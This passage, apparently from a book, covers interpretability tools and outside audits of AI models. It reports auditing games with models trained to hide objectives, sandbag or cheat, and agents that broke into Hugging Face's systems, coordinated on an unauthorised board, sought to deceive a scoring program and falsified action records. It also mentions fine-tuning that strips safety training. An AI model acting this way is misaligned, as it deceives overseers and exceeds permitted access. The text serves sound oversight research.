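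The lookup feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The volumes started around 1960, so the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the 9 + 9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in an astronomical table, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

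When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer here too and found the same parallel routes as before. The model had clearly explained a correct way to do the sum, but not the way it had used, even though nobody had given it a hint to conceal or a reason to mislead anyone. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, while its method of adding came from the adjustments made during training.

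### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs cover only a small part of the computation. For another medical prompt, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had weighed the two possible diagnoses against each other.

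Once somebody has paid for the transcoder, a trained person can usually see the overall picture of a graph in one or two hours, though follow-up experiments take longer. An auditor with 1,000 refusals would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to look at each graph once and, at the same success rate, would get about 250 satisfactory accounts. Those 250 would not be a random sample of the refusals, because the method works better on some prompts than on others.

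Outsiders can now use circuit tracing too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts replications and extensions of this work by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. An auditor of a closed commercial model still needs the developer's cooperation.

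### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor following a model through its development may care more about what the latest round of training changed than about everything the model computes. Model diffing, which compares the internal activity of two versions of a model, is the closest that interpretability research has come to an audit of iterative development.

The simplest approach is to run one autoencoder on both versions of the model and look for features whose activity has changed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the malicious-character pattern in GPT-4o this way, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. But an autoencoder trained on the old version may have no feature for a concept that appeared later.

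A crosscoder deals with this by learning one list of features for both versions. It runs the same text through models *A* and *B* and writes

*x*(*A*) ≈ *f*₁*d*₁(*A*) + *f*₂*d*₂(*A*) + …

*x*(*B*) ≈ *f*₁*d*₁(*B*) + *f*₂*d*₂(*B*) + …

The strengths *f* are the same in both lines, but each feature has a separate pattern in each model. If a feature's two patterns are about equally large, the models share it. If its pattern in *A* is close to zero, the feature seems to be new in *B*. The auditor gets a short list of features to investigate without having to guess in advance what changed.

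The list can contain false entries, because the penalty that keeps the number of features down can also shrink weak ones to zero. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.4 in the old model and 2 in the new one, and the crosscoder is trained to minimize the squared error plus the size of the value it stores. For the old model, storing 0 gives the lowest total, 0.4² = 0.16. For the new model, storing 1.5 gives the lowest total, 0.5² + 1.5 = 1.75. The crosscoder therefore records 0 for the old model and 1.5 for the new one, so training appears to have created the concept when it only strengthened it.

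As a result, an auditor could attribute a behaviour to the wrong training stage. Selecting a fixed number of the strongest features, instead of penalising features for their size, avoids this shrinkage. The auditor can also check whether the seemingly new pattern appears in the old model's reconstruction error, and whether adding it to the old model produces the new behaviour.

Some comparisons show how training builds on what a model already contains. Lindsey and colleagues found general features for harmful requests that were active mainly in conversations with the assistant. These drew on features for particular kinds of harmful content, which were active mainly in ordinary pre-training text. Fine-tuning seems to have combined existing concepts into a broader one.

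A newer method compares versions without training a dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in activity at one layer affects what the model writes, now or later in the text. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(chosen layer)

where *h* is the model's list of numbers. Multiplying the current activity by *J*, and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words that this activity makes the model more disposed to write. They call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of rates of change.

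The team applied the lens to a commercial Claude model and to the base model Anthropic had made it from. In one prompt, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and feeling no more pain. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the commercial model, but "pain", "now" and "feels" for the base model. The two models then gave similar answers in the examples the team studied, so comparing only their outputs would not have revealed the change.

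In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. They used 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared near the top of the lens's list as the answer began.

| Checkpoint | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| Before the special training | Almost none |
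| After fine-tuning on documents about cheating | Many |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

An auditor could use such a series to find the stage at which something changed, and here would start with the documents. The interpretation is less certain, because a model just trained on many documents about cheating in code may associate coding with the subject of deception without any intent to deceive. The researchers also knew which words to count. If the rental supplier's fine-tuning had introduced a bias against tenants from a certain district, a list of words about deception would probably not reveal it.

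### Error and missing attention

Every reconstruction leaves part of the model's activity unexplained. In the study by Ameisen and colleagues, the largest transcoder for the small model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, adjusted for the size of the activity, and used an average of 88 features per word-piece. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of about 21.7 percent and used an average of 235 features per word-piece.

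The errors also leave gaps in the graphs. In a representative graph, features rather than errors supplied 80 percent of the input to the important nodes, but a stricter score that counted only complete explanations from the prompt to the output was 61 percent. When researchers change the activity inside the replacement model, it responds somewhat differently from the original model, and the discrepancies grow from layer to layer.

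Circuit tracing also left attention unexplained at first. The graph could show that information about a surname had reached the last word of an application, but not why the model had moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention as interactions between features. This addresses the problem in principle, but it doesn't remove the reconstruction error.

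Gurnee and colleagues found that the size of a pattern is a poor guide to its importance, which partly addresses the concern about the unexplained remainder. The part of the activity that their lens can express in a few words accounts for at most 10 percent of the total variation. They split the patterns for particular concepts into this part, typically 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and the rest. They then asked a model to think of an item, such as a sport, and replaced one part of that item's pattern with the same part of another item's before the model answered. Replacing the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the larger part scaled to the same strength.

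The same result gives an auditor reason for caution. The small part matters most when the model reports something or has to pass an intermediate result to an unfamiliar task. Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic processing can go on outside it, and they accept that a well-practised bad behaviour might too. A direct association between a surname and "Refuse" seems a good candidate. The lens also covers only concepts whose name is a single word piece. Its results are largely unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the other layers it sometimes produces lists that the researchers cannot interpret. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least check the basic technique.

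### Simpler methods that do as well

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical tests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe, about the simplest kind of detector, is a single weighted sum of the model's activity, fitted to separate prompts that people have labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. Because of this and related work, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

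*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks. Autoencoders at first seemed to help find false correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, members of the team write that promising results had misled them several times, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on alternative methods.

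*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites some studies with favourable results, in which autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier, find unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model producing a certain kind of text. Each study examined one example in detail, and the studies varied in how rigorously they compared autoencoders with other methods.

A better reply is that probes and autoencoders serve different purposes. To train a probe, someone must have named the concept and labelled examples of it. An auditor who already suspects discrimination by surname doesn't need an autoencoder, but an autoencoder can suggest a concept that nobody had thought to test, such as a link between blank fields and concealment. A successful probe also shows only that the model's activity contains information about the concept, not that the model uses it. The negative results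 concern detection, so they don't refute using features to generate hypotheses, but anyone who claims that autoencoders find more has to show it.

### Readable features and rival circuits

Autoencoders trained on networks with random parameters can also produce features that people find readable. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activity still differs between inputs because the text itself has structure, so an autoencoder can pick out, say, all the places where the word "landlord" occurs. A readable label therefore doesn't prove that training gave the model a concept, and researchers should run the same autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model to see how much of the result remains.

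Interventions are less open to this objection than labels are. A random network cannot name state capitals, so no change to its features could make it answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". But the design of these experiments guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's actual output.

More than one circuit can also fit the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025. Suppose a model requires a guarantor when exactly one of two warning signs is present. It could check whether there is at least one sign and then exclude cases with both. Or it could check for the first sign without the second, check for the second without the first, and require a guarantor if either check succeeds. Both procedures give the same result for every possible applicant, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

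Ameisen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their own tools. They gave the small model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what" and made one graph with cross-layer transcoders and another with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into features at an early layer, which makes it easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

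Researchers have also published several descriptions of how models add. One team describes a collection of rules of thumb, while another describes numbers as positions on a helix that the model rotates, much like the clock that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. Ameisen and colleagues think their parallel routes are broadly compatible with both descriptions, but don't claim to have found the simplest way to divide up the computation.

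This doesn't necessarily prevent a useful audit. If two circuits predict the same result for every change the auditor cares about, it doesn't matter to the applicant which is right. If their predictions differ, the auditor can make the change and see which prediction holds. In the guarantor example, suppressing an internal signal for "both signs present" would affect the first procedure but not the second. But an auditor who has found one circuit that works should not report it as the only possible explanation.

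Failing to find a fault is even weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned rhymes in the others or their method had missed the planning. They warn that their tools would quite likely miss a computation that matters for safety, and that a search that finds nothing should reassure an auditor only slightly.

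### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using a black box for such decisions. She argues that an explanation built afterwards can't always agree with the black box, because if it did, it could replace the black box. People who rely on the explanation will therefore sometimes be wrong about the decision, and they won't know when. She also disputes the common belief that simple models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful fields such as income and years of rental history.

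Her argument is strong for the rental agency's verdict. An auditor can read the scoring formula without an autoencoder. To justify replacing a formula that an auditor can read, the agency would have to show that a language model predicts arrears better, and nothing in the example suggests that it would.

The argument is harder to apply to language, since nobody has a short formula for reading an employer's letter. The closest test in language models is OpenAI's 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers. In an ordinary transformer, the usual design for a language model, each neuron connects to many others. OpenAI trained small models and forced most of their weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections and the circuits for simple tasks were easier to follow.

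A model with these restrictions is less capable than an ordinary model trained with the same resources. Some loss is expected if an ordinary network really is a compressed version of a larger one with a single meaning per neuron, because the readable network can't save space by using one neuron for several meanings. Researchers may still learn from small readable models what to look for in larger ones, but commercial models may use different circuits.

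An agency could combine the two approaches. A language model would read the bank statements and letters and fill in the applicant's income and years of rental history, and the formula would make the recommendation. The language model could still make unfair mistakes, for instance by misreading statements from foreign banks more often than those from domestic banks. But each mistake would appear as a wrong number on a form, which an employee or the applicant could check against the document.

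## What auditors are given and what their audits have found

Most of the methods described so far depend on what a developer is willing to share. An auditor with an ordinary customer's account can resubmit a tenant's application under a different surname. Tracing a circuit requires the model's parameters, and rerunning part of the training requires checkpoints and data. To learn why the supplier chose one mixture of data over another, the auditor will probably have to ask the people who made the choice.

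### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The table applies them to the rental model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and read outputs | How often the model refuses, and which changes to an application alter the verdict |
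| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word-piece | Whether a refusal was a near tie or almost certain |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the supplier's servers, without copying the parameters | Features, circuits, and how the model behaves after further training |
| White-box | The parameters themselves | The same, on the auditor's own machines |
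| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the results of the supplier's own tests | Whether the data include lists of evicted tenants, and what the supplier knew before release |

Outside-the-box access, which can include technical help from the developer's staff, doesn't come automatically with the other kinds, so an auditor who has only the model's parameters can't read the training data. An auditor who has only the supplier's documents and data can't submit an application to the model.

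### The case against relying on queries

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked mainly by querying the models and reading brief documents such as model cards. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this is too little for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that typical tests don't trigger.

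Suppose the rental model goes wrong on one application in 10,000. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault. If the model handles all 1,000 correctly, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. A chain that screens 200,000 applicants a year could still receive up to 600 wrong verdicts annually.

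Queries also test the whole system at once. When a filter blocks the model's worst answers, the auditor can't tell how the model would behave if the filter failed. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access helps an auditor search for failures. The gradient shows which changes to an input would bring the model closer to a bad answer, so the auditor doesn't have to try changes blindly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that an auditor writing test questions in plain English would be very unlikely to think of.

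An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A model that refuses all dangerous requests in a query test may therefore answer them after a short training run. This matters most if criminals could steal the parameters or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

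Internal access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from queries alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. The argument is sound, but classifiers would seldom fail in this way, because a language model represents much of what it reads, presumably including the surname on a rental application. A classifier can detect such information but can't show whether the model uses it.

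Auditors also benefit from access to documents and data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that earlier users had overlooked. If documents show that an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers, the auditor knows which biases to test for. The developer's test results show what it has already tested, so the auditor can test other things. They also show whether the developer released the model despite knowing about a fault, which no analysis of the parameters could reveal.

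*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works with any system design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also examines when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. However, the paper goes too far when it describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, given the evaluation gap between tests and real use.

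### Why developers hold back

Developers worry that an auditor might leak the parameters. Competitors could then use a model they had not paid to train, and criminals could fine-tune away its safeguards. Giving auditors data and logs could also breach privacy, since the rental supplier's worked examples might contain real tenants' bank statements.

Some developers have also denied that auditors need such access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated.

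They propose several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. A developer could let auditors run their own analyses remotely while the parameters stay on its servers. In one version, auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on these, and submit the finished tests for the developer to run on the real model. The rental supplier could provide mock data about invented tenants, so the auditor would never handle a real bank statement.

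Such an interface is hard to design. Sharing a small subset of the parameters probably does little harm, but sharing certain results of the model's internal calculations could let someone reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate the dispute.

Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and laws can add penalties for leaks, as they do for financial auditors, who must also avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors do, because rival companies regularly try to hire those employees.

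Access has since improved, though mostly at the developers' discretion. OpenAI reports that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. The developers also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and decided how much of it METR could publish.

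### Audits of models with a planted fault

Nobody can tell how many faults an ordinary audit has missed. In an auditing game, researchers avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In the first, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. In the second, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and auditors could not identify these models with black-box access alone.

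Four teams are too few to show which tools work best, and no team can play the same game twice because it would already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that could question a model and use auditing tools. They also built a much larger set of models to investigate.

The researchers started with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours. These included favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, agreeing with users who were wrong, and giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using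 either a milder or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confessions, they had 56 models.

The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This criterion is generous, because an auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false, would soon lose the developer's trust.

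Three of the tools let the investigator prompt the model in ways other than asking an ordinary question. One supplied the opening words of the model's answer, one had the model write the user's next message, and one gave it plain text to continue without any conversation format. Each came in a simple version, in which the investigator wrote its own inputs, and an assisted version, in which a second AI model wrote a varied set of inputs and returned all the results. Other tools included summaries of tests run by the automatic auditing program Petri and several methods that read or changed the model's internal activity. The table gives some of the overall results.

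| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, assisted | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2 |
| Supplying the answer's opening words, assisted | 51.6 |
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Summaries of Petri's tests | 30.9 |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

The assisted tools clearly performed best, although none of them uses the model's internals. Without assistance, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often failed to use them. In two thirds of the attempts where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did.

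Tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with stronger training of that kind, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, which is consistent with their poor results in comparisons with simpler methods.

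Internal tools did help in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools. No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. When the investigator had that model write the users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the favouritism in almost every attempt.

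Extra evidence could also harm an audit, or fail to improve it even when the evidence was relevant. When the researchers changed a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

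The investigator's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained a model as on the tools. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, it succeeded in 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having a model continue plain text probably works well on the first group because those models were trained on documents that describe their own behaviour and tend to reproduce them. An auditor doesn't know in advance which group a commercial model resembles.

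The results weaken one part of the argument for white-box access, since the investigator found more faults with well-designed queries than with internal tools. Even these queries may require the developer's cooperation, because a commercial chat service may not let users remove the conversation format or write the start of the model's reply. The investigator never saw the training data. An auditor who could search the 40,000 documents would presumably have found many of the planted behaviours in minutes.

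Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because they deliberately trained in each behaviour and narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside a model. They cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, in which an AI investigator compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than investigators that relied on prompts. This comparison requires the model from before fine-tuning, which a developer has but a customer usually doesn't. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the same tools.

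### An investigation after the fact

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing cybersecurity problems on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved and why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is one of the most detailed public accounts of what an outside team can establish from a developer's records.

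The team had two main records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a message board they had set up without permission. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. The team also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. It could not question the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident. It also could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

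METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The team originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. In the first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The extra time allowed the team to correct some misunderstandings. For example, the researchers had thought a recurring term on the board referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

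METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of flaws in the benchmark. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would show them how to deceive it. In fact, OpenAI was not running any such check.

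The evidence for this conclusion is fairly strong. The researchers had reasoning that the agents wrote while they worked and messages that they sent to one another, and could trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, so they didn't have to rely on a model's later explanation. Coordinating hundreds of agents over several days also requires written plans, so the agents would have had difficulty keeping their purpose out of both their reasoning and their messages. However, a chain of thought can still leave out part of what influenced an agent. METR was also cautious, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by this aim and calling its answers preliminary.

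METR also reported gaps in the records. To check how complete they were, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

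The largest weakness came from the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of word-pieces, so the team had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. It missed a large amount of data for an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it described plainly malicious acts too kindly. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

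OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR stated that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

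The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR could not investigate this. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a fuller investigation into whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects it to take weeks or months.

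### What developers publish and what governments can demand

Few people will ever examine a developer's records on site, so everyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual survey, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and how they build them. The average score was 40, compared with 58 in the previous edition. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last.

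Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The previous edition gives a better idea of where the gaps are. Developers disclosed least about the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, scoring 46 percent, compared with 61 percent for the model itself and 65 percent for its distribution and use. The index covers the training process, but it only measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether anyone has checked the disclosure against the company's records. The models also change faster than the index, which in 2025 scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4.

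NIST's July 2026 draft templates for public documentation could make such disclosures easier to compare, but they cover documents that developers write about themselves. A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, from August 2026, is an evaluation framework that covers tests of the model. NIST has no power to make developers follow either.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission can request the documentation and, if that isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies, can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission would still learn about the training process mainly from documents, so the Act's value for auditing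 that process depends on what the developer recorded.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual independent audits. An annual audit could cover a company's records and procedures, which change fairly slowly, but it would be a poor guide to a particular model, because companies change their models much more often than once a year.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A CNBC article, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, reports that the accord encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord left open who would pay these evaluators, what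 they could see and whom they would report to.

Anthropic has said that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. It chose the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that condition. Financial auditors in the United States work under rules meant to prevent this kind of conflict.

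OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The table summarises the terms as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi, a blogger on AI policy.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
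| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and correct training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These agreements cover more of the training process than the Hugging Face investigation did. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to checkpoints, training data and records of changes OpenAI made during training. One claim it will test is that training did not reward models for working against their developers. METR can sample checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run and examine the text the model produced during that run, which an auditor who arrives after release usually cannot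 recover.

But this is not the employee-level access that Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

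Employees may also be reluctant to talk to auditors. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which is a serious omission for an audit of the development process.

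Giving auditors deep access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Readers of the public report could not have known this, because METR found it by comparing that report with a private version and other internal data.

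Anthropic redacted some of the findings in METR's review that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a passage by METR quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies to speed up too. Those reasons may be good, but an audit is supposed to rest on evidence that others can examine, and the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement instead.

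Apollo's agreement with OpenAI at least leaves readers with less to guess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something that Apollo can't establish independently and OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.
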